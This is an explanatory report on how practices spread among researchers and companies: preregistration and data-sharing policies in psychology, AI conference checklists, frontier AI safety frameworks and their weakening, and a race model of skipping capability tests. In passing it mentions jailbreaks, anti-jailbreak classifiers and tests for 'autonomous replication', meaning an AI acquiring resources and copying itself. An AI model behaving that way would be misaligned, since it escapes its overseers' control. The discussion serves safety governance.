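Psychologists have had no equivalent of the 2005 rule. Reformers built free registries, including the Center for Open Science's OSF and a simpler site called AsPredicted, and then relied mostly on argument, example and badges. Preregistration was almost absent from psychology when they started. According to Simonsohn (2023), in *Preregistration Prevalence*, the word first appeared in *Psychological Science*, in the sense of registering a study, in January 2014.

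*Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2024) gives the best estimate for psychology as a whole. It used a random sample of 200 empirical articles from all English-language psychology journals in 2022 and another 200 from the 50 most cited journals, and checked that each preregistration could be opened. Simonsohn looked at every 2022 paper in four top journals that publish experiments. *A Methodological Metamorphosis* has the newest figures, covering 15,634 articles in six leading journals from 2004 to 2024. People read half of those articles and used a language model to help with the rest.

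| Articles | Year | Share with a preregistration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All psychology journals | 2014–2017 | 2% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| All psychology journals | 2022 | 7% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| 50 most cited journals | 2022 | 14% | Hardwicke and colleagues |
| Four top journals for experiments | 2022 | 43% | Simonsohn |
| Six leading journals | 2024 | 40% | *A Methodological Metamorphosis* |

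The figures differ mostly because they come from different journals. Preregistration suits experiments best, and about 70 percent of the articles in the field-wide sample reported no experiment. Simonsohn also counted a paper as preregistered if any one of its studies was. Persuasion and tools have worked in the top experimental psychology journals, where preregistration went from nearly unknown to common in a decade. It remains rare elsewhere in the field, with a margin of error that runs from 2.5 to 12 percent. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports a similar pattern in sports science, where 10 percent of studies overall were preregistered, compared with 13.8 percent in the top quarter of journals.

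Of the randomized trials published in leading clinical journals in November 2010, 61 percent were registered, five years after the editors' deadline. Comparing this rate with psychology's is not fair, because a randomized trial always has a plan to register and many psychology papers have none in the usual sense. The medical rule may also explain some of psychology's uptake, however. Of the 14 articles with a working preregistration in the field-wide sample, five had used a clinical trial registry, probably because of that rule.

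Hardwicke and colleagues cite a survey of 90 psychology journals, most of which had no explicit policy on a range of open practices. Simonsohn wants journals to adopt a "preregister or justify" rule for experiments and to reject papers that have neither a preregistration nor a compelling excuse. Requiring a practice is the last of Nosek's steps, and the field's most selective journals may now be ready to take it.

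### Open data: mandates, badges and a trial

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed on a demanding rule for sharing data, which became known as the Bermuda Principles. Laboratories were to release any assembled DNA sequence longer than 1,000 base pairs, preferably within 24 hours, without waiting to publish a paper. The main funders, the Wellcome Trust in Britain and the National Institutes of Health in the United States, expected the same of the sequencing centers they paid for. Few centers could do the work and few organizations could fund it, so a center that wanted to withhold its data had almost no other funders to turn to.

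Psychology journals had less control over their authors, and *Psychological Science* began by offering a reward. From January 2014, authors could earn a badge, printed at the top of the paper, for putting their data in a public repository. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared 838 of the journal's articles with 1,640 from four psychology journals that offered no badges. Before 2014, an average of 2.5 percent of *Psychological Science* articles reported open data. The share reached 39.4 percent in the first half of 2015. In the other four journals, it stayed between about 2 and 5 percent.

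Data were also more often available and complete when an article had a badge. All 46 articles that earned one had data at the stated location, and the data appeared complete for 38. In the comparison journals, 37 articles directed readers to a website or repository, but the data were there for only 15 and complete for 6. Kidwell and several co-authors worked at the Center for Open Science, which designed the badges, but they preregistered the study and published their data.

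Later results were much less encouraging. The journal *Biostatistics* had offered similar badges since 2009. In *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics*, Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2018) estimated that the badges raised data sharing by 7.6 percentage points and had no effect on code sharing. Data sharing had also begun to rise before the journal introduced the badges.

In a later randomized trial, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) recruited authors with papers under review at the medical journal. All the recruits received an email about sharing data, and a random half also learned that they could earn a badge for it. Of the papers that remained in the study, authors shared data for 2 of 57 in the badge group and 2 of 54 in the other group.

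Random assignment rules out explanations that a before-and-after study cannot. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett report the criticism that *Psychological Science* changed other policies around the time it introduced badges. Psychologists were also worried about results that other laboratories could not repeat, and those who favored openness may have started sending their papers to the journal that rewarded it. The four comparison journals help account for trends that affected all of psychology, but not for anything that happened only at *Psychological Science*.

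The trial has weaknesses too. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues wanted 171 papers in each group. With the 80 they recruited, they had only a 60 percent chance of detecting a rise in sharing from 8 to 20 percent, and exclusions left them with even fewer papers. The odds ratio was 0.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 9.0. Authors shared data for 2 of 57 papers, so badges almost certainly did not raise sharing to anywhere near 39 percent, but a gain of several points, like the one at *Biostatistics*, would fit the data well. Many medical researchers must also consider patients' privacy, so a badge that persuades psychologists to share data might not persuade them.

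The two studies also tested different things. The Center for Open Science values badges partly because they show readers that others in their field share data. If badges work that way, their effect should build as more badged papers appear and should reach everyone who reads the journal. The *BMJ Open* trial promised badges to some authors by private email, so it could measure how much an individual author wants a badge but not this social effect. In terms of complex contagion, those authors got an incentive without any visible adopters. Testing the social effect would require assigning whole journals to offer badges or not and following them for years. The growth at *Psychological Science* did speed up over the first eighteen months, which is consistent with a social effect, although a study that Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite found that it stopped in 2016.

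A stricter rule seems to have increased data sharing more than either badge did. From March 2015, the psychology journal *Cognition* required authors to publish their data. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, found that the share of articles stating that their data were available rose from 25 to 78 percent, and the share with data that others could in principle reuse rose from 6 to 49 percent.

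Because sharing was already on the rise, they used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before the rule and another after it:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × post + β₃ × time × post

Here p is the probability that an article has a data statement, time is counted in 50-day units from the start of the rule, and post is 0 for articles submitted before the rule and 1 for those submitted after. The coefficient β₁ measures the trend before the rule, β₂ the jump when it began, and β₃ any change in the trend afterwards.

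Before the rule, the probability that an article had a statement grew by about 4 percent every 50 days. When the rule began, the probability jumped by a factor of 1.53, equivalent to going from 40 in 100 articles to about 61. It then grew faster than before. The estimate is not conclusive, because a new editor-in-chief arrived at the same time as the rule and authors could read about the rule online three months in advance. A jump of this size at the date of the rule is still better evidence than a simple comparison of averages.

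A rule's content matters as much as its existence. *BMJ Open* required every paper to include a statement on data sharing, and every paper in the badge trial had one. In most of these statements, researchers offered the data on request, and in about 40 percent they reported having nothing more to share. Only five of the 111 papers had data in a repository. In 2016 the medical editors' committee, which had been so effective on registration, proposed requiring researchers to share their clinical trial data. Researchers objected that this was not feasible, and in 2017 the committee settled for requiring a statement. Gatekeepers need authors to send them good papers, and they can back down when a practice takes authors more than a little work.

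The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, which Nosek and others first published in 2015, let journals and funders choose among rules of different strengths. The current version, from 2025, covers seven research practices, including study registration and the sharing of data and analysis code. At the first level, authors disclose whether they have followed the practice; at the second, they must share the material and cite it; and at the third, an independent party certifies that they have done so properly. Rowhani-Farid and colleagues count more than 5,000 signatory journals. But signing does not commit a journal to any particular level, and an author can satisfy a first-level rule on data by writing that the data are not available.

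Hardwicke and colleagues found that the share of psychology articles with open data rose from 2 percent in 2014–2017 to 14 percent in 2022. *A Methodological Metamorphosis* reports a share of 73 percent in six leading psychology journals in 2024. In political science, *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* reports that the share of statistical papers with open data rose from about 11 percent in 2010 to 26 percent in 2021. Of the 41 journals that published the most such papers, 11 had open data for more than half. *Psychological Science* has moved up Nosek's sequence. Since 2024 it has expected authors to share their data and materials unless they can justify an exception.

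### What AI conferences have required

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which accept or reject full papers as journals do. A paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, can determine where a doctoral student works next, so its organizers have the same kind of power over authors as medical journal editors.

In 2019, the organizers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used the submission process to make results easier to reproduce. Authors had to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper, with questions such as how they had chosen their settings and how many times they had run each experiment. The organizers also told authors that they expected code with accepted papers, but did not require it. Joelle Pineau, who led the reproducibility program, and her colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters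 in 2019.

Pineau and her colleagues could not separate the effect of the checklist from that of the code policy, because both were introduced together. Code sharing was also spreading by other means. Earlier in 2019, ICML, another leading conference, had only encouraged authors to submit code, and about two-thirds of its accepted papers ended up with some. The code policy, which stopped just short of a requirement, may therefore have added something to a trend that was already strong. It also helped that sharing code was already, in Nosek's terms, possible, easy and rewarding. Researchers could put code online with little effort, and others cite and build on code they can run.

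In 2020 NeurIPS tried a requirement more closely related to safety. Every paper had to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and possible good and bad consequences for society. NeurIPS also set up an ethics review for papers that worried the technical reviewers. The organizers reported that thirteen of the more than 9,000 submissions went through this review and that they rejected four of them on ethical grounds.

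The separate statement lasted one year. Many authors had found it hard to write, particularly those with theoretical results and no foreseeable product. In 2021 the organizers replaced it with an item in a longer checklist, which asks authors whether they have discussed potential negative effects anywhere in the paper. ICML later adopted the idea and by 2025 required an impact statement from everyone, but authors who see nothing in particular to discuss can meet the requirement by copying a standard sentence that ICML supplies.

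NeurIPS still required the checklist in 2025 and rejected papers submitted without one. The questions cover reproducibility, social impact, and safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "no" and explain why, and the organizers told reviewers not to reject a paper for that alone. ICLR, the third of the big conferences, required authors to disclose any significant use of language models in their 2026 submissions and could reject papers that failed to do so. It encouraged statements on ethics and reproducibility but did not require them.

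These rules mostly require disclosure. None of them made a dangerous-capability test a condition of acceptance, and such a rule would be hard to write, since most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with a model that could cause severe harm. A conference could reasonably require any paper that proposes such a test to describe it fully enough for others to run. That would put some tacit knowledge into writing, which would help evaluators who don't know anyone at the leading companies.

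### Whom a gatekeeper can bind

Journals, funders and regulators can each bind only the researchers who need what they control. Zarin (2018), in *Deborah Zarin Chicago Fall 2017 Meeting Presentation*, compares three American and international rules on clinical trials. The journal editors' policy covers all trials, whoever funds them, but requires only registration. A 2016 federal rule also requires researchers to report results, for most trials of drugs and devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. The National Institutes of Health also requires results from every trial it funds. Journal editors would struggle to require results, because they have no power over a researcher who never submits a paper.

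The Human Genome Project ran into this limit in 1998, when the company Celera set out to sequence the human genome with private money. Celera had no public grant to lose and did not follow the Bermuda Principles. *Science* wanted Celera's paper, and Celera could have announced the genome without the journal. In 2001 *Science* published the results even though Celera kept the data on its own website, with restrictions on commercial use, instead of depositing them in the public database.

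AI companies are in an even stronger position than Celera. They publish their system cards on their own schedule and can release a model without a journal, a conference or a research grant. Many of their researchers care about conferences, which help them build careers and help employers recruit. A conference rule can shape how those researchers describe an experiment, but it doesn't affect a model they never submit. If the rule became a burden, the company could tell its staff to publish less. Universities and nonprofit evaluators depend far more on publication, so these rules would most constrain people who don't decide when a powerful model is released.

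A gatekeeper could influence release decisions only if it controlled something the companies need, such as customers, computing power or permission to sell. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the EU market, and some governments have begun to write frontier safety frameworks into law. A large customer could refuse to buy a model without evidence of outside testing. But a customer acting alone would have less power than the medical editors, because the developer could sell to someone else. The editors succeeded partly because authors had few good alternatives to their journals. A customer might also accept a certificate without checking it, as some journals accepted a statement that data were available on request.

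## The view that competition and reputation spread practices between companies

When Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, no law, conference or large customer required one. By the end of 2025, eleven other companies had published their own. Anthropic attributes this partly to competition. AI companies compete for staff, customers and the trust of governments as well as for the best model, so a company that looks careless beside its rivals has a reason to catch up.

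### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic (2026) calls this process a "race to the top," in which companies "are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken" their safeguards. Anthropic hoped that its policy would encourage rivals to write similar ones, and that these would become voluntary standards or shape new laws.

Part of the argument is that the first company to adopt a practice shows that it is feasible. Anthropic's policy called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model might give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical or biological weapons. To meet this standard, the company built classifiers, which are programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It activated the safeguards in May 2025, with what it describes as a reasonable burden on its operations. This made it hard for a rival to argue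 that such protection would ruin a product. Anthropic reports that some companies have since installed similar classifiers.

The view also holds that companies keep to their safety policies to avoid embarrassment. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch these policies in 2023, and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that a policy can work even if its commitments aren't ironclad, because a company will try not to fall short of a standard it has publicly linked to safety. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) without something like its policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and they were more willing to help once everyone knew that the leadership had publicly backed the goal.

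Karnofsky expects embarrassment to work between companies too. If several of them publish reports on the risks of their models, outsiders can compare the reports, and a company with a poor one will feel pressure to improve it. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he knows the case well but isn't neutral.

### Three reasons organizations grow alike

Sociologists have long studied how organizations come to resemble one another. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, a paper that first appeared in 1983, gave three reasons:

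- Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organization depends on. An AI company may write a framework because a minister asks for one.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A company that doesn't know how to manage severe risks may copy a company that seems to know.
- Normative pressure comes from shared professional training and standards. Safety researchers who learned from the same people may write similar frameworks at different companies.

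One of their cases was WNET, a public television station in New York that struggled with deep government funding cuts under the Reagan administration. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* recounts that the station faced coercive pressure to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. The station also faced the other two pressures, which grow as an industry becomes more professional and people move between employers.

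Competition can also make organizations alike, but *The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture on the paper's history, treats this as a separate process. Where competition is fierce and only the best performers survive, the survivors resemble one another. The other three reasons apply where competition does not have this effect. AI companies compete fiercely over their models' capabilities, but none has gone out of business for lack of a safety framework. It is also hard to tell whether a framework works, and this kind of uncertainty leads organizations to imitate one another.

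The dates when companies adopted frameworks can help distinguish these explanations. If governments drove adoption, frameworks should appear around official requests and deadlines. If companies imitated a leader, their frameworks should resemble the leader's and come later. If shared training mattered most, the earliest adopters should be companies whose researchers already knew one another, and their frameworks should use the same terms. A race to the top would look much like imitation, except that companies should keep adopting frameworks and trying to outdo one another after any deadline has passed.

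### From a proposal to twelve frameworks

METR, then called ARC Evals, named the idea a "responsible scaling policy." *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state which dangerous abilities its current protections can handle, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model's abilities exceed what those protections can handle. For example, suppose a developer found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting that help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it couldn't stop thieves from stealing the model's weights, it would have to secure them as well as possible and develop no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

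METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

Anthropic's policy dates from September 19, 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. That month Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. The request covered nine areas, and the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" first. The government wanted companies to decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before they slowed or paused their work. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists six companies that published their answers on October 27: Anthropic, OpenAI,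 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

OpenAI was already working on its own framework. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the company's update for the British summit to October 26. OpenAI released a first version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind followed with its framework in May 2024, days before the summit in Seoul. Anthropic's statement that both companies adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, which took eight months.

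In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit if they had not already done so, and four more companies signed later. The next summit was held in Paris in February 2025. That month, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published frameworks, and xAI released a draft.

Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarized its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Three of these are Chinese, but the others are American, French and Emirati, so nationality can't be the whole explanation.

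The number of frameworks has barely changed since the Paris deadline. METR counted twelve in March 2025, and Williams and Freund gave the same number a year later in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI.

### What companies copied

The twelve frameworks share a general form, but many leave out parts of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which parts each company included.

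| Element | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Plans for internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
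| Testing meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies reserved the right to change their frameworks and stated some intention to provide oversight, both of which require little of them. Nearly all promised to secure their models' weights, which can be expensive but also protects a company's most valuable property from competitors. Only seven committed to testing that draws out everything a model can do, which takes tacit knowledge that companies can't copy from a rival's document.

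METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. This is a more surprising omission, because all four companies signed the Seoul commitments. According to the UK Government, the signatories agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep severe risks below their thresholds.

Companies also chose to guard against different risks. Eleven frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons in some form. Only six cover AI that automates AI research, although METR lists this among the three most common concerns. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. A company could therefore publish a framework without accepting Anthropic's view of which risks matter most. METR's comparison shows only whether a framework includes an element, so judging how strong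 that element is requires a closer reading.

### Which reason fits the dates

Government pressure fits the evidence best. Many frameworks appeared when a deadline arrived, and almost none appeared afterwards. The pressure was mild, since no signatory faced a penalty and eight of the twenty had published no framework for severe risks by the end of 2025. Governments had companies promise publicly to meet a date, and those that missed it would arrive at the Paris summit with the promise unkept. Reputation still mattered, but if companies had been in a race to the top, more of them should have published frameworks after February 2025.

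OpenAI's case is harder to interpret. It announced its own plans only five weeks after Anthropic's policy, and the British request came in between. OpenAI also presented its work as progress on voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, before Anthropic's policy existed. It could have been responding to Anthropic, to governments or to both.

Shared professional knowledge probably also played a part. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the catastrophic risks the company meant to track. This was METR's term for an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. METR's staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for such abilities before its release in March 2023. METR also credited much of its proposal to Paul Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI. Two companies that talk to the same evaluators can end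 up with similar policies even if neither is watching the other, so it is hard to tell in this case whether the similarity is evidence of competition or of close professional ties.

Imitation explains the content of companies' frameworks better than their timing. Williams and Freund say many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, which would explain why firms as different as Naver and Amazon produced the same kind of document.

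The early adopters' example may have had its greatest effect through governments. OpenAI described the Seoul commitments as including a pledge to publish frameworks like the one it had already adopted. Officials could ask sixteen companies for a specific document because a few had shown it could be written. The early adopters also had a reason to welcome the request, since they had already done the work their competitors were being asked to do.

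### From voluntary policy to law

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework explaining how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law lets the company choose those thresholds. A violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

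The European Union's Code of Practice requires more of companies that sign it. In the passages that METR quotes, signatories agree to sort each severe risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. But the EU's AI law also binds companies that don't sign, and the European Commission can now enforce it with fines.

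Anthropic counts these rules as a success for its policy, and Williams and Freund agree that the rules built on voluntary frameworks. Karnofsky has found that officials care a great deal about whether a practice is feasible without slowing the industry, so they are far more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody does yet. The practice did pass into law this way, but lawmakers adopted the parts of the frameworks that burdened companies least. Karnofsky also says that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

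Legally requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may also discourage ambitious promises, because each added commitment creates legal risk. Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. The separation probably also makes that policy easier to change.

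### When rivals do less

METR recognized in 2023 that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that policies include an exception for this situation. A developer that had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation, could continue if rivals posed an unacceptable risk. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe.

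Anthropic's first policy had an exception of this kind, but Williams and Freund report that it covered only an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It might lower its safeguards, while pressing the American government to act, if a rival passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and kept overall risk from rising meaningfully.

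Then, in February 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its policy and dropped the commitment to pause if it could not make its models acceptably safe. It gave several reasons:

- The risk depends on every leading developer. If one pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research.
- Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Nor did it have strong evidence that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study ended, more powerful models were available.
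- Politicians had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible."

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the reasoning more bluntly when he told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

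Karnofsky adds that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, with little obvious benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think that Anthropic was better off admitting its limits than leaving in place a promise it would not keep. They also valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models,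 including models used internally. But they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Anthropic had weakened parts of the policy earlier. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current level. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the standard so that security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Other revisions strengthened the policy. One added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and another let the company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Anthropic has issued nine versions in less than three years, so checking whether it kept a commitment requires first finding out which version applied.

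The July 2026 finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also diluted or dropped pledges to pause looks like what Williams and Freund feared. Anthropic's example can't explain all of it, because OpenAI's clause about rivals came ten months before the third version of Anthropic's policy. Still, companies that watch one another can copy a weaker commitment as easily as a stronger one. Powell says the theory he developed with DiMaggio also needs to explain how established practices weaken, and the pause commitment is a good example of that gap.

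Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a version of the race to the top in the form of conditional promises. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, which could do or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if it must. If any competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though not necessarily by delaying.

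When two companies each agree to be as careful as the other, the result depends on where they start, because neither has a reason to lower strong safeguards or raise weak ones. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong commitments and reserve the right to weaken them. It now starts lower, with its existing ASL-3 protections as a minimum, and promises to do more if others do or if it has a clear lead. Its promise to match competitors' safety depends on all of them, so a single careless rival releases Anthropic from it. In terms of complex contagion, this promise requires every competitor to act, whereas Carl needed to know only two adopters before he took up a test.

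The underlying disagreement is about how rivals would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. Karnofsky thinks that, given such ambiguous evidence, most people would have seen it as a false alarm, and some companies close behind the leaders would have treated it as an opportunity. No leading company has tried a long pause on its own, so neither view has been tested. Events so far fit a limited version of the race to the top. Competitors have copied documents and classifiers, which let them keep releasing models, while promises to stop have weakened.

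### Whether public rankings change conduct

A ranking should strengthen competition over reputation, because it lets customers, job candidates and journalists compare companies without reading a dozen frameworks. METR takes a simple approach in its list and names the signatories that have published nothing, while the Future of Life Institute gives companies grades.

Meta's rise from an overall F in December 2024 to a D in July 2025 is weak evidence that grades work. Meta published its framework between those two editions of the index, but it probably would have done so anyway. It had promised the framework in Seoul, before the Institute released its first index, and the Paris deadline fell between the two editions.

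Rankings have had little visible effect on frameworks at the companies with the worst marks. METR publicly listed Mistral and Z.ai as signatories with no framework, but neither had published a full one by July 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Karnofsky says the pressure from such comparisons depends on how worried people are about AI risk. A company whose customers choose models by price and ability may lose very little if it gets a failing grade.

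Rankings could still have smaller effects that don't show up in overall grades. To look for them, the Institute could list comparable practices, randomly choose half to grade in its next edition, and announce the choice in advance. If companies then improved faster on the graded half, the ranking would be the likely cause. The reviewers would need to check what companies do as well as what they publish.

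## The view that rivalry, secrecy and law keep practices from spreading

AI companies copy a rival's safety documents more readily than they copy its delays. People who think rivalry blocks safety practices explain this by saying that a company that delays may fall behind its rivals, even if the delay would benefit everyone. A practice can therefore stall even if every company understands it and thinks it worthwhile. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to learn cheaper ways to be safe, and antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down together.

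People inside the companies describe the same problem. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow," according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned of a commercially driven race to the bottom and called for slower progress in AI capabilities.

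### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

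Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. µ determines how much capability matters compared with caution. When µ is large, a team gains relatively little speed by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or any other team is, and that all choose the same level of safety. Each then wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

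*s* = µ / (*en*)

At that level, no team can do better by changing only its own safety. If the formula gives 1 or more, teams choose complete safety, which with two teams requires µ to be at least 2*e*. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

### Two companies and one costly test

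Companies usually decide whether to adopt a particular practice rather than choosing from a sliding scale. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to run a thorough dangerous-capability test before releasing a model. Again µ and *e* are both 1. A company that tests has a safety of 1. Skipping the test lowers its safety to 0.8, so it causes a disaster in one in five of the races it wins. Testing sets a company back by 0.2 in the race.

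If both companies test, or neither does, each wins half the time. If only one tests, it wins only when its capability is more than 0.2 above the other's, which happens with a probability of (1 − 0.2)² / 2, or 32 percent. The company that skips wins the other 68 percent of the time and avoids disaster in four-fifths of those cases, or about 54 percent of the time overall. Because *e* is 1, each company cares only about its own chance of winning without a disaster:

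| | The other company tests | The other company skips |
|---|---|---|
| This company tests | 50% | 32% |
| This company skips | 54% | 40% |

Each company would rather they both test (50 percent) than both skip (40 percent). But each does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so neither tests. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. More contact between the two research teams would not help by itself, because both already know how to run the test and what it is worth.

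### What reverses the result

Fairly small changes to the numbers can lead both companies to test. The next table shows the value of each choice to a company that values its own success at 100.

| Change | If the other tests: test or skip | If the other skips: test or skip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 or 54 | 32 or 40 | Both skip |
| The test takes half as long | 50 or 48 | 40.5 or 40 | Both test |
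| The test takes no time | 50 or 40 | 50 or 40 | Both test |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 75 or 70 | 59 or 60 | Each tests if the other does |
| Enmity falls to 0.4 | 80 or 74 | 65 or 64 | Both test |
| Skipping brings a penalty of 9 | 50 or 45 | 32 or 31 | Both test |

The rows about time relax the original model's assumption that each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability. Doubling µ would have the same effect as halving the time the test takes. A regulator or a large customer could impose the penalty. A penalty of 5 would keep a company testing if its rival already tested, but would not make it test first.

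When enmity is 0.5, each company is willing to test only if it is confident that the other will too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25 percent if nobody knows anyone's capability, 50 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 52 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is barely ahead takes very little care. By this reasoning, a company that publishes its model's test results could intensify the race by showing rivals how close they are. But the result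 concerns secrecy about capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide a better way of testing, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need.

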